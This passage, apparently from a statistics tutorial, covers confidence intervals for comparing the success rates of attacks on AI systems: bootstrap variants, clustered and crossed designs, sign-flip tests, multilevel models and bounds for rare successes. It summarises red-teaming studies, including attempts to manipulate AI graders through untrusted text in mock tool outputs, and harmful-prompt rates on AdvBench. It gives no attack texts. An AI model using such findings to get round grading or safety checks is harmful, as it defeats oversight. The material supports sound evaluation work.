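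$$T^*=\max_b \frac{|D^*(b)-D(b)|}{\mathrm{SE}(b)}.$$

The band is $D(b)\pm c\,\mathrm{SE}(b)$, where $c$ is the value that 95% of the draws stay below. With a single budget and a roughly normal distribution, $c$ is about 1.96. With 20 budgets, it would be about 3.02 if their results were independent and 1.96 if they were perfectly correlated. For real curves, $c$ falls between these values because neighboring budgets share most of their responses. The standard error is zero at any budget where every draw gives the same difference, for instance because neither attack has succeeded yet. The analyst has to leave these budgets out of the maximum.

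A band is wider than separate intervals, but unlike them it lets an author pick the budget at which the new attack does best after seeing the curve and still make a valid claim about that budget, because $c$ already allows for the search. This holds only for budgets that were included in the maximum.

### Percentile, BCa and studentised intervals

The interval in step 6 is the percentile interval. It is easy to compute, stays within the range of possible differences, and can extend further on one side of the estimate than the other. But it uses the distribution of the draws without correction, so if that distribution is skewed or off-center, the true difference can fall beyond one end more often than the other.

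Efron's BCa interval (short for bias-corrected and accelerated) also reads its ends from the sorted draws, but it moves the cut-off points. It uses two corrections. The first, $z_0$, is the normal quantile that matches the share of draws below the original estimate, so it is zero when exactly half of them are below. The second, $a$, allows for a standard error that changes with the true value. The analyst estimates it by leaving out one cluster at a time. With $D_{(-j)}$ for the difference without cluster $j$ and $\bar D$ for the mean of these values,

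$$a=\frac{\sum_j(\bar D-D_{(-j)})^3}{6\big[\sum_j(\bar D-D_{(-j)})^2\big]^{3/2}}.$$

In place of 2.5% and 97.5%, the cut-offs are then

$$\Phi\!\left(z_0+\frac{z_0+z}{1-a(z_0+z)}\right),\qquad z=-1.96\ \text{and}\ +1.96,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the six datasets, $z_0$ and $a$ are both about 0.03 (counting ties as half below). The cut-offs move to 3.7% and 98.4%, and the interval becomes −0.83 to −0.08. The shift toward zero comes mostly from dataset 3, the only one in which B was ahead.

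A studentised interval treats the standard error as uncertain too. Each draw gives its own standard error, $\mathrm{SE}^*$, and a ratio $t^*=(D^*-D)/\mathrm{SE}^*$. With $t^*_{0.025}$ and $t^*_{0.975}$ for the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of these ratios, the interval runs from

$$D-t^*_{0.975}\,\mathrm{SE}\quad\text{to}\quad D-t^*_{0.025}\,\mathrm{SE}.$$

This is the bootstrap's version of the $t$ distribution, and it tends to give wider intervals when there are few clusters. But every draw needs a standard error, either from a formula or from a second bootstrap inside the first, and in small studies that standard error can be zero. In the example, 68 of the 46,656 draws contain only datasets with identical differences (datasets 4 and 6 both have −0.8), so $\mathrm{SE}^*$ is zero and the ratio doesn't exist. Draws with nearly identical differences produce very large ratios.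 The interval's ends can also fall outside the possible range.

In theory, the coverage error at one end of a percentile interval shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$ for $M$ clusters, while the error for the two refined methods shrinks faster, in proportion to $1/M$. This matters most when a decision depends on one end, such as when a team asks how much worse B could be. For a difference in success rates with several dozen similar clusters, all three intervals are usually close. When they disagree, the analyst should look for one or two clusters with a large influence on the result. None of the three methods solves the problem of having only six clusters. With so few, percentile and BCa intervals tend to be too narrow.

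### Nested data: redraw the top level only

The bootstrap gave a standard error of 0.189 points for new datasets, while the usual formula gives 0.207. The bootstrap figure is smaller because the bootstrap in effect divides the sum of the six datasets' squared deviations by six, while the formula divides it by five. Multiplying 0.189 by $\sqrt{6/5}$ gives 0.207. With 50 clusters, the gap would be only 1%.

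A more serious error is to redraw at every level. The invented data are nested. Each dataset has its own goals, each goal has its own runs and each run has its own seed, so run 3 on one goal has nothing in common with run 3 on another. Drawing datasets, then goals within each drawn dataset, then runs within each drawn goal counts the lower-level noise more than once.

The reason is that a dataset's average already contains the luck of its goals and runs. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the true differences between datasets, $n$ the number of goals in each, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the five-run paired difference between goals within a dataset. The observed dataset averages then have a variance of $\tau^2+\sigma^2/n$, and redrawing datasets alone gives, on average,

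$$\frac{M-1}{M}\left(\frac{\tau^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2}{Mn}\right).$$

The terms in parentheses include both kinds of variation with the right weights. Redrawing goals as well adds roughly another $\sigma^2/(Mn)$ to the variance. In the example, that raises the variance from 0.036 to 0.056 and the standard error from 0.189 to 0.237. Redrawing the runs too raises the standard error to 0.270.

| What the computer redraws | What stays fixed | Standard error (points) | Suitable for |
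|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within each goal | Datasets and goals | 0.130 (0.145 after correction) | Reruns of the same goals |
| Goals within each dataset | Datasets | 0.144 | New goals from the same six sources |
| Datasets | Nothing | 0.189 (0.207 after correction) | New datasets |
| Datasets, then goals | Nothing | 0.237 | None of these |
| Datasets, then goals, then runs | Nothing | 0.270 | None of these |

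The correction factors are $\sqrt{5/4}$ for five runs and $\sqrt{6/5}$ for six datasets. With these corrections, the first three rows agree with the formulas for the three estimands. In each of these rows, the bootstrap resamples a single level, holds everything above it fixed and carries along everything below it.

Double counting errs on the side of caution because it overstates the uncertainty. If there were many datasets and the true difference were the same in all of them, redrawing goals as well as datasets would double the estimated variance and make the standard error 41% too large. A team could miss a real difference between two attacks, or fail to show that a cheaper attack is good enough.

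Biloš, Wilson and colleagues avoid this error in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). They studied models that predict one column of a table from example rows, and measured how much eight kinds of corrupted data lowered their accuracy on 24 datasets with five seeds each. They averaged the five seeds within each dataset, then resampled the 24 paired differences, so the noise from seeds enters only once. The most damaging corruption for one model, TabICLv2, lowered its accuracy by 10.1 points (interval 3.4 to 18.7).

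That interval is meant to apply to new datasets, but five of the 24 are not separate sources, since they consist of different measurements of the same 2,000 handwritten digits. A stricter analysis would resample those five as a single unit, which would leave 20 units.

### Crossed data: one seed, every goal

Seeds and goals are crossed when an attack trains one component per seed and uses it on every goal. The results then form a table with a row for each goal and a column for each seed. An unusually hard goal affects a whole row, and an unlucky seed affects a whole column. Neither goals nor seeds are the top level, so the algorithm above has no single top-level unit to draw.

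The paired difference for goal $g$ and seed $s$ is the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the goal, an effect of the seed and a remainder that belongs to that combination. With $G$ goals and $S$ seeds, the variance of the overall average is

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{goal}}}{G}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{both}}}{GS}.$$

Consider a second invented case, separate from the comparison of A and B, with 200 goals, five seeds shared by the two attacks, and standard deviations of 5 points for goals, 1 for seeds and 10 for the combinations. The three parts of the variance are

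$$\frac{25}{200}+\frac{1}{5}+\frac{100}{1000}=0.125+0.2+0.1=0.425,$$

so the standard error is 0.65 points. Seeds have by far the smallest standard deviation and still contribute the largest part, because there are only five of them. An analyst who took the 1,000 paired differences as independent would compute $\sqrt{126/1000}=0.35$, little more than half the correct value.

Adding goals cannot bring the standard error below 0.45, because the seeds' share of 0.2 would remain even with an unlimited number of goals. Doubling the goals to 400 lowers the standard error to 0.56. Doubling the seeds to ten instead lowers it to 0.52 with the same number of runs, but each new seed also requires training another component.

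Redrawing only the goals, with all five seeds carried along, gives about 0.47. That is a correct answer for someone who will reuse the same five trained components on new goals. It leaves out the variance between seeds, because every draw contains the same five. Redrawing only the seeds gives 0.55 after the correction for their small number, which is correct for new seeds on the same 200 goals. Adding the two variances and subtracting the part that both include recovers the full answer:

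$$0.225+0.3-0.1=0.425.$$

Economists often use a formula of this kind for data with two sets of clusters. But Davezies and colleagues point out that the result can be negative on real data, where all the terms are estimates.

### The pigeonhole bootstrap

A bootstrap for crossed data has to resample both goals and seeds. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studies a method that draws rows and columns independently, each with replacement, and keeps every cell where a drawn row meets a drawn column. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) gives an example with participants who respond to test items. If a draw contains one participant twice and one item three times, each of that participant's responses to that item appears six times. In an attack comparison, goals correspond to participants and seeds to items.

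Owen wrote about very large tables, such as Netflix's film ratings, which have over 100 million entries. On average, a rating in that table shares its film with about 56,200 ratings. A bootstrap that resamples single ratings understates the variance that comes from films by about that factor.

The pigeonhole bootstrap instead overestimates the variance. It counts the goal and seed effects about once, but the variation of individual goal-seed combinations up to three times: once when it redraws goals, once when it redraws seeds and once when it crosses the two. Owen describes the excess as mild if each goal and seed has many results and the combinations don't dominate the variance. The invented case meets neither condition, since each goal has only five results and the combinations account for 100 of the 126 units of variance. For a complete table of this size, the average bootstrap variance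 is 0.54 instead of the correct 0.425. This makes the standard error 0.74 instead of 0.65, or 13% too large. In the worst case, the variance would be three times its correct value and the standard error 1.7 times.

The statistician Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no method in a very broad class of resampling schemes gives an unbiased estimate of this variance, even for a complete table in which all effects of one kind have the same variance. In the invented case, the difficulty arises because whole rows and columns must stay together to preserve the goal and seed effects, but they also carry the noise of the individual combinations.

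Owen considers correcting the estimate by subtracting twice the variance given by a bootstrap of single results. This correction depends on having many goals and many seeds. With five seeds it would overcorrect, giving a standard error of 0.54. It can also produce a negative variance, and Owen suggests that a slightly wide distribution may be preferable.

Studies with a third crossed factor, such as several judges who all score every result, need a more general bootstrap. Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, replace redrawing with random weights. Each goal, seed and judge gets an independent weight with mean 1 and variance 1, and each result gets the product of its three weights. The resulting variance estimate counts variation that belongs to a combination of $k$ factors about $2^k-1$ times, or up to seven times for three factors. This overcounting matters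 little if the separate effects of goals, seeds and judges account for most of the variance of the average.

Davezies and colleagues prove that pigeonhole intervals approach the correct coverage as the number of clusters grows, for averages and for many more complicated statistics. The number of clusters has to grow in every dimension, so the theorem doesn't cover a study that goes from 200 goals to 20,000 but stays at five seeds. Their simulations suggest that the method can still work very well with as few as five clusters per dimension for two crossed factors, or three for three factors. Simulated data may be better behaved than attack results, though, so five seeds are a bare minimum.

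Gros and Gleave (2026) use essentially this design in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*. They tested whether language models that grade answers become harder to manipulate when the untrusted text arrives as the output of a simulated software tool. For each condition, they ran 18 automated searches (three attacker models with six seeds each). Each search produced one attack text, and they tried every text on the same 60 test items.

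The paper's bootstrap redraws both the searches and the items 10,000 times and uses percentile intervals. Every attack text is combined with every item, so the design is crossed and drawing the two independently is appropriate, although the paper calls the redraws nested. Each draw uses the same items for all conditions, which keeps the comparison paired. On a math-grading task, the simulated tool raised the success rate against GPT-5.4 by 31.6 points, with an interval from 13.1 to 49.9.

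The method counts the variation of single combinations up to three times, which widens that interval. But it also redraws only six searches within each attacker model, which reduces the variance due to seeds by a sixth and narrows the interval. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

Gros and Gleave also report a measure that emphasizes strong attacks, the success rate at the 75th percentile of the 18 searches. Deriving a standard error for this measure would be awkward, but the bootstrap only has to recompute it in each draw. The same comparison gives a difference of 53.8 points, with an interval from 7.1 to 84.2. This interval is about twice as wide as the one for the mean because the 75th percentile depends on a few of the strongest searches.

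Gros and Gleave state that both intervals cover only new seeds and new items for the same three attacker models. Judging by the spread they report among the 18 searches, an interval for the mean that ignored which attacker model ran each search would extend nearly 25 points to either side, compared with 18 points in the paper. Much of the variation therefore seems to be between attacker models, and three models are too few to predict what a fourth would achieve.

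## Few clusters and rare successes: the bootstrap's failures and its rivals

When the six datasets are treated as a sample of all datasets of their kind, the percentile bootstrap gives an interval of −0.85 to −0.12 points for B − A. This interval excludes zero, but it is too narrow. Its standard error is slightly too small (0.189 points instead of 0.207), and its multiplier is roughly the normal 1.96, which assumes that the true spread between clusters is known exactly. A study that happens to draw six similar datasets therefore gets a short interval, even if the interval's center is far from the true difference.

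If the cluster averages follow a normal distribution, an interval with both faults covers the true value about 87% of the time with six clusters, 90% with ten and 94% with fifty, instead of the intended 95%.

With two clusters, the bootstrap can produce only three values: one cluster's average, the other's, and the midpoint. The percentile interval runs from one average to the other, so it contains the true value only if one average is too low and the other too high, which happens about half the time. With one cluster, every draw is identical and the interval has no width.

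### Coverage on real benchmarks

Much the same happens with real test results. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school math problems into templates and fills each one with different names and numbers. A small math model attempted every problem 64 times. Qiu treated the score over the whole pool as the true score, drew 1,000 evaluations of 100 problems each, and counted how often a 95% interval contained that score.

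| Templates × problems per template | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage if problems count as independent | Coverage of the template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Every row has 100 problems, but the score varies more than three times as much in the last row as in the first. Bootstrapping over templates is much better than treating the problems as independent, but with ten templates it still misses the true value 15% of the time. Qiu also kept the mix of three difficulty levels fixed, so those ten templates include only three or four per level.

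SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Qiu drew sets of 40 tasks and scored 129 published systems on them. The interval from bootstrapping over repositories contained the true value 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and never with one. Part of this shortfall is bias, because drawing repositories with equal probability lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points. With a single repository, the interval that ignores clustering still contained the true value 83% of the time, so a bootstrap over too few clusters can be worse than no correction.

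### The design effect

Clustering costs precision according to a formula from survey research. Suppose each cluster has $m$ results with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two results in a cluster have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the cluster's average is

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\big[m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\big]=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The factor $1+(m-1)\rho$, called the design effect, is the ratio of the variance to what it would be if the results were independent. On GSM-Symbolic, $\rho$ was about 0.74, so ten problems per template give a design effect of 7.7, and 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Going from five to ten problems per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

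A tiny correlation also matters if clusters are large. In the invented example, treating datasets as a sample raises the variance of B − A from $0.144^2$ to $0.207^2$, a design effect of about 2. With 200 goals per dataset, that corresponds to a $\rho$ of 0.005.

Because $\rho$ is hard to estimate from few clusters, Qiu proposes borrowing it from earlier results on the same benchmark or from a pilot study. The analyst computes the ordinary interval as if all problems were independent, then widens it by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. For the score of a single attempt, this raised coverage on the concentrated designs to 0.93–0.98 on GSM-Symbolic and 0.94–0.95 on SWE-bench, even with a single repository. Results from as few as three earlier systems were nearly as useful as results from ten.

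The remedy failed for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage was 0.85 with 20 templates and 0.76 with ten. The estimates of $\rho$ for this score ranged from 0.00 to 0.61 depending on which 15 questions were in the pilot, but Qiu could not fully separate this instability from other possible causes of the low coverage. This is a serious limitation for attack research, where papers often report the best of many attempts.

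An analyst comparing attacks also needs the $\rho$ of the paired difference, which can be very different from the $\rho$ of a single success rate. Qiu studied only single scores and found that, even on one benchmark, $\rho$ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the middle 90% of systems. A value for B − A would have to come from earlier comparisons of similar attack variants, and few teams have published any.

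### Simulations with a known answer

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals on simulated data. The CLT (central limit theorem) justifies the normal multiplier in large samples. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in total. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

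With 100 independent questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, with 10,000 draws, also fell well short of its target coverage, while Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals came close to theirs.

In the clustered simulation, each group of questions had its own success rate, which varied around the overall rate. Neither the normal interval nor its clustered version reached the intended coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model with a separate rate for each group reached it at every sample size.

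But that model had a considerable advantage because it had the same structure as the program that generated the data. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the test with overall success rates that didn't match the model's assumptions, and the model still did well. They did not change the assumed form of the variation between groups. That variation was also strong. By the formula they used, the correlation within a group averages about 0.6, which is closer to the correlation in Qiu's math templates than to that in the software repositories.

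They also simulated paired comparisons, where the normal interval did poorly in small samples if the two models differed a lot, but covered about as well as the Bayesian interval if their true success rates were equal. Two variants of one attack are much closer to the equal case. For A and B, the number of datasets is therefore a bigger worry than the normal approximation for 1,200 goals.

### Better standard errors and a wider multiplier

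The simplest repair keeps the average and changes its standard error and multiplier. With $N$ goals in $M$ datasets, the clustered standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{M}{M-1}\cdot\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{c=1}^{M}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2.$$

The inner sum adds up all of a dataset's deviations before squaring, so the formula accounts for any correlation within the dataset. It assumes only that different datasets are independent. For the invented data it gives 0.207, the same value as treating the six dataset averages as six observations.

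A normal multiplier then gives $-0.5\pm1.96\times0.207$, or −0.91 to −0.09. The $t$ distribution with $M-1=5$ degrees of freedom has a multiplier of 2.57, which gives −1.03 to +0.03. The larger multiplier allows for uncertainty in the standard error, and the interval now includes zero. The p-value rises from 0.016 to 0.06.

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) point out in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, that the standard proof justifying the $t$ multiplier for a small number of large clusters requires equal cluster sizes and correlations that fade within each cluster. A shift that affects every goal in a dataset violates the second condition, because it doesn't average out, however many goals the dataset has. The $t$ interval for A and B must therefore rely instead on the true differences being roughly normally distributed across datasets, which six values cannot confirm.

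Unequal dataset sizes cause another problem, because a large dataset pulls the overall average toward itself, which makes its deviations from that average look too small. The CR2 correction, which Robert Bell and Daniel McCaffrey introduced in 2002, scales the deviations up to compensate. For a plain average over goals, it drops the factor $M/(M-1)$ and instead divides each dataset's squared sum by one minus that dataset's share of the goals. This multiplies the squared sum by 1.67 for a dataset with 40% of the goals and by 1.11 for one with 10%. In the invented example every share is one sixth, so CR2 also gives 0.207.

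CR2 is exactly unbiased if all results are independent and have equal variance, and only approximately unbiased otherwise. MacKinnon and colleagues report that a stronger version, CR3, typically gives the most reliable tests but is sometimes too cautious. With either correction, six datasets still provide only five degrees of freedom, so an analyst still needs a $t$ multiplier.

### Flipping signs

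A sign-flip test needs no standard error. If A and B were equally good, B could just as well have been 0.8 points ahead on a dataset where it was 0.8 points behind. The analyst keeps the sizes of the six differences, goes through all $2^6=64$ combinations of plus and minus signs, and counts how many give an average at least as far from zero as −0.5.

The six sizes are 0.4, 1.1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. Their average is −0.5 or lower only if all six are negative, all but the 0.2 are negative, or all but the 0.3 are negative. Reversing every sign in these three combinations gives three more that are equally extreme, so the p-value is $6/64=0.094$.

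The test assumes that under the null hypothesis each dataset's difference is symmetric around zero, which is stricter than assuming an average of zero. A variant that is slightly better on most datasets and much worse on a few could have a true average of zero and still violate the symmetry assumption.

Sign flips can also produce an interval. The analyst subtracts a candidate value from all six differences and keeps the candidate if the test does not reject it at 5%. With six datasets, the p-value falls below 5% only when all six shifted values have the same sign, so the interval runs from the lowest difference to the highest, here −1.1 to +0.3. With five datasets, the smallest possible p-value is $2/32=0.063$, so no result could be significant at 5%.

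The choice of unit matters as much for the sign-flip test as it does for the bootstrap. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library whose sign-flip test works on individual test items and tries every combination of signs when there are at most 12 items. Applied to the 1,200 goals, such a test would treat them as independent and give a p-value of around 0.0005. To draw a conclusion about new datasets, an analyst should enter the six dataset averages instead.

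The wild cluster bootstrap extends the idea to regressions. Colin Cameron, Jonah Gelbach and Douglas Miller proposed it in 2008 for data with few clusters. The analyst first fits the regression with the difference between the attacks fixed at zero. The analyst then picks clusters at random, flips the signs of all the residuals in those clusters, and refits the model, repeating these steps many times. The p-value is the share of refits in which the difference, divided by its clustered standard error, is at least as large as in the real data.

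For a plain average over equal datasets, the wild cluster bootstrap reduces to the sign-flip test and again gives 0.094. It is more useful when datasets differ in size or the analysis adjusts for other variables, and MacKinnon and colleagues recommend it as a routine check. It still assumes independent clusters, and it cannot provide a useful test with only one dataset because, as Qiu notes, methods of this kind can use only the clusters in the sample.

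### Mixed models

A mixed model describes the sources of variation explicitly. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, writes the score of model $m$ on question $i$ in cluster $c$ as

$$s_{i,c,m}=\mu+\alpha_m+u_c+\delta_{i,c}+\varepsilon_{i,c,m}.$$

Here $\alpha_m$ is the quality of the model, $u_c$ and $\delta_{i,c}$ are normally distributed shifts for the cluster and the question, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining noise. Leaving out the question term loses the benefit of pairing. In a comparison of six models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects, the standard error of a difference was 1.57 points without that term and 1.30 with it, compared with 1.28 from the ordinary paired formula.

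The equation has no term for a difference that varies between clusters, so its standard error applies to the same subjects, not to new ones. To compare A and B, the analyst has to add a shift for each combination of dataset and attack. With equal datasets, the model then gives the same standard error of 0.207 and the same $t$ interval. It has advantages when datasets are unequal, results are missing or the analysis covers several attacks at once.

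A mixed model can also fail without warning. Mandujano Reyes describes a simulation in which the data were clustered, but the software estimated both variance components as zero and so treated all results as independent. With six datasets, even if the true variance between datasets were the 0.13 estimated in the example, about one study in five would produce an estimate of zero, and the model would then give roughly the standard error for fixed datasets. Analysts should therefore always publish the estimated variance between datasets alongside the interval.

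### Bayesian multilevel models

A Bayesian multilevel model has the same layers but averages over all values of the variance between datasets instead of committing to one estimate. It starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses which values are plausible before seeing the data, and then weights them by how well they fit the data. This avoids a sudden switch to an estimate of zero. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides a framework for such models from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. It is designed for ordinary question sets and for agent evaluations, where tests are expensive and results are nested. The NIST report by Keller and colleagues also uses statistical models to estimate accuracy beyond the questions tested.

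*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares multilevel models from the HiBayES software with the cluster bootstrap. The bootstrap's estimates changed substantially between data regimes, while the multilevel estimates of how much reasoning affects performance were four times less sensitive to the regime. This stability is an advantage when data are scarce, but a strong prior will stabilize even an inaccurate estimate.

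The invented example shows how much the prior can matter. Suppose each dataset's observed difference is its true difference plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.35 points, and the true differences vary with a standard deviation of $\tau$. If the prior gives every positive value of $\tau$ equal weight, the 95% interval for B − A is −1.09 to +0.09. If it puts about 95% of its weight on values below 0.2 points (a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1), the interval is −0.80 to −0.20. The narrower prior can be defended for two variants of one attack, but an analyst who uses it has largely assumed that B's deficit is similar across datasets, instead of using the six datasets to test this.

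### Whether B's deficit is resolved

| Method, with the six datasets as a sample | 95% interval for B − A (points) | Excludes zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | −0.85 to −0.12 | Yes |
| BCa bootstrap | −0.83 to −0.08 | Yes |
| Clustered standard error, normal multiplier | −0.91 to −0.09 | Yes |
| Clustered standard error, $t$ with 5 degrees of freedom | −1.03 to +0.03 | No |
| Sign flips | −1.1 to +0.3 | No |
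| Bayesian, equal weight for every $\tau$ | −1.09 to +0.09 | No |
| Bayesian, small $\tau$ assumed | −0.80 to −0.20 | Yes |

An author who chose the method after seeing this table could report either answer, so the choice should come before the runs. For a comparison like this one, the $t$ interval is the best default. The percentile bootstrap and the normal multiplier are known to give intervals that are too narrow with six clusters, and the second Bayesian interval needs outside evidence about $\tau$. The sign-flip interval makes weaker assumptions than the $t$ interval, but with six datasets it can't be narrower than the full range of the results.

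By that standard, B's half-point deficit is distinguishable from zero for these six datasets (−0.78 to −0.22) but not for new ones. The second conclusion is borderline, because if a seventh dataset left the average and the spread unchanged, the $t$ interval would be −0.97 to −0.03, which excludes zero.

The evalstats package, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces, avoids the choice by giving no statistics for fewer than 15 observations. Under that rule, six dataset averages would get no interval. That seems too strict here, since the $t$ interval shows that an average deficit much larger than one point is unlikely.

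### Success rates near 0 or 1

Rare successes cause a similar failure even when there are many independent goals. If an attack fails on all 520 goals, the formula $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ gives a standard error of zero, so the normal interval runs from 0% to 0%. The bootstrap gives the same interval because every resample contains only failures. If an attack succeeds on every goal, both methods give an interval from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width intervals in real results from a test with 20 tool-use questions and a math contest with 15 problems.

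The Wilson interval, from 1927, avoids the problem by computing the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed rate. It contains every $p$ that satisfies

$$|\hat p-p|\le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $z=1.96$. Solving this for $p$ gives the two ends,

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

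The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities. With $k$ successes, the upper end of the 95% interval is the success rate at which $k$ or fewer successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which $k$ or more would. Its coverage is never below 95%, but it is often wider than necessary, which is why Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals. Because its coverage is guaranteed, it is a reasonable choice for supporting a claim that an attack almost never works.

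| 95% interval | 0 successes in 520 | 1 success in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% to 0% | −0.18% to 0.57% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.58% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.73% | 0.03% to 1.08% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 0.71% | 0.005% to 1.07% |

With a single success, the bootstrap interval looks plausible, but its upper limit is about half what it should be.

The same thing happens to a paired difference when A and B agree on every goal, because the paired standard error is then zero. The analyst can instead put an upper bound on the probability of disagreement, since the two success rates can't differ by more than that. If A and B agree on all 520 goals, the Clopper-Pearson interval limits the difference to 0.71 percentage points in either direction.

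### What zero successes in 520 trials can show

For zero successes there is a shortcut. The probability of no success in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting it to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three. For 520 trials it gives 0.58%, and the exact bound is 0.57%, or one success in 174 attempts. Both bounds are lower than the 0.71% in the table because they put the whole 5% error on one side.

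Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. If a model's true rate of harmful responses were 1%, it would have only a 0.5% chance of giving no harmful responses to the 520 prompts. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 59.4%. Seeing no harmful responses is therefore good evidence against a rate of 1% but almost no evidence against 0.1%. Reducing that 59.4% chance to below 5% would take 2,995 prompts.

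Kaur also compares pairs of possible success rates. Seeing no successes in 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%. Comparing two systems is harder. Detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power, using a one-sided test on separate samples, would take about 3,700 prompts per system. Pairing reduces that number if attacks mostly succeed on the same prompts in both systems.

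These calculations all depend on what counts as a trial. Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model lists four harmful outcomes among 328 prompts, which gives an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the model answered each prompt five times, and Kaur points out that one can't tell from the published numbers how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Similarly, an expert who sends a hundred messages and adapts each one to the last reply has carried out only one trial.

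Prompts built from the same template aren't independent either. Suppose the 520 prompts come from 52 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within families. The design effect is 1.9, so the prompts seem equivalent to 274 independent ones, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.1%. Kaur advises against putting this "effective" number into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which needs a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own success rate. That model gives a bound of 0.82% here. The shortcut is too pessimistic in this case because a design effect describes variances, not the probability of seeing no successes.

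The correlation of 0.1 has to come from earlier tests, as in Qiu's method, or from a cautious guess, because the 520 results include no successes and so have no variation from which to estimate it. In the worst case, all ten prompts in a family always share the same outcome, leaving 52 independent trials and an upper bound of 5.6%.

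## Testing that a new attack is no worse than an established one

A team that wants to save computing by replacing attack A with attack B needs an upper bound on how much weaker B could be. A noninferiority test checks whether this bound is below a margin, the largest drop in success rate the team will accept. The margin here is 1 percentage point, although analysts disagree about how to choose one.

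### Why a non-significant difference doesn't show equality

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compares language models with compressed versions that store their numbers less precisely to save memory. In one comparison, both versions had the same score on 198 questions, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of 1.0, the highest possible. But compression had turned 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right. With these 68 discordant questions, the difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{68}/198$, or 4.2 points, and a 95% interval from −8.2 to +8.2. The compressed model could well be several points worse on new questions of the same kind.

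A high p-value means only that the data contain little evidence against equality, and a small study can't provide much evidence either way. In *Stateful CARS*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) gave customer-service agents a memory of failed tool calls so that the software could block similar calls later. On 15 tasks, the number solved rose from 7 to 8 with one model (p = 1.0) and fell from 3 to 1 with another (p = 0.5). The second p-value implies that only two tasks were discordant. The exact test can't give a p-value below 0.5 with so few, so it could not have detected any harm. Even if the memory had changed no outcomes, the Clopper-Pearson limit for 15 tasks would have ruled out only differences of more than 22 percentage points. Shihab and colleagues rightly call these comparisons inconclusive and don't claim that the memory is harmless.

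Treating "not significant" as "equally good" also rewards researchers for collecting less data. The difference between A and B has a p-value of 0.13 with one run per goal and about 0.0005 with five. A team following this rule would therefore adopt B after one run per goal but reject it after five.

### The noninferiority test

Let $\delta$ be the true value of B − A and $\Delta$ the margin. The noninferiority test reverses the burden of proof, so B counts as too weak until the data show otherwise:

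$$H_0:\ \delta\le-\Delta\qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ \delta>-\Delta.$$

With $\hat d$ for the observed difference, the analyst rejects $H_0$ at error level $\alpha$ if

$$\frac{\hat d+\Delta}{\mathrm{SE}}>z_{1-\alpha},\qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad \hat d-z_{1-\alpha}\,\mathrm{SE}>-\Delta.$$

The second form gives the practical rule that B passes if the lower confidence limit is above $-\Delta$. If B's true loss is exactly $\Delta$, it passes by chance with probability $\alpha$, and if the loss is larger, the probability is lower.

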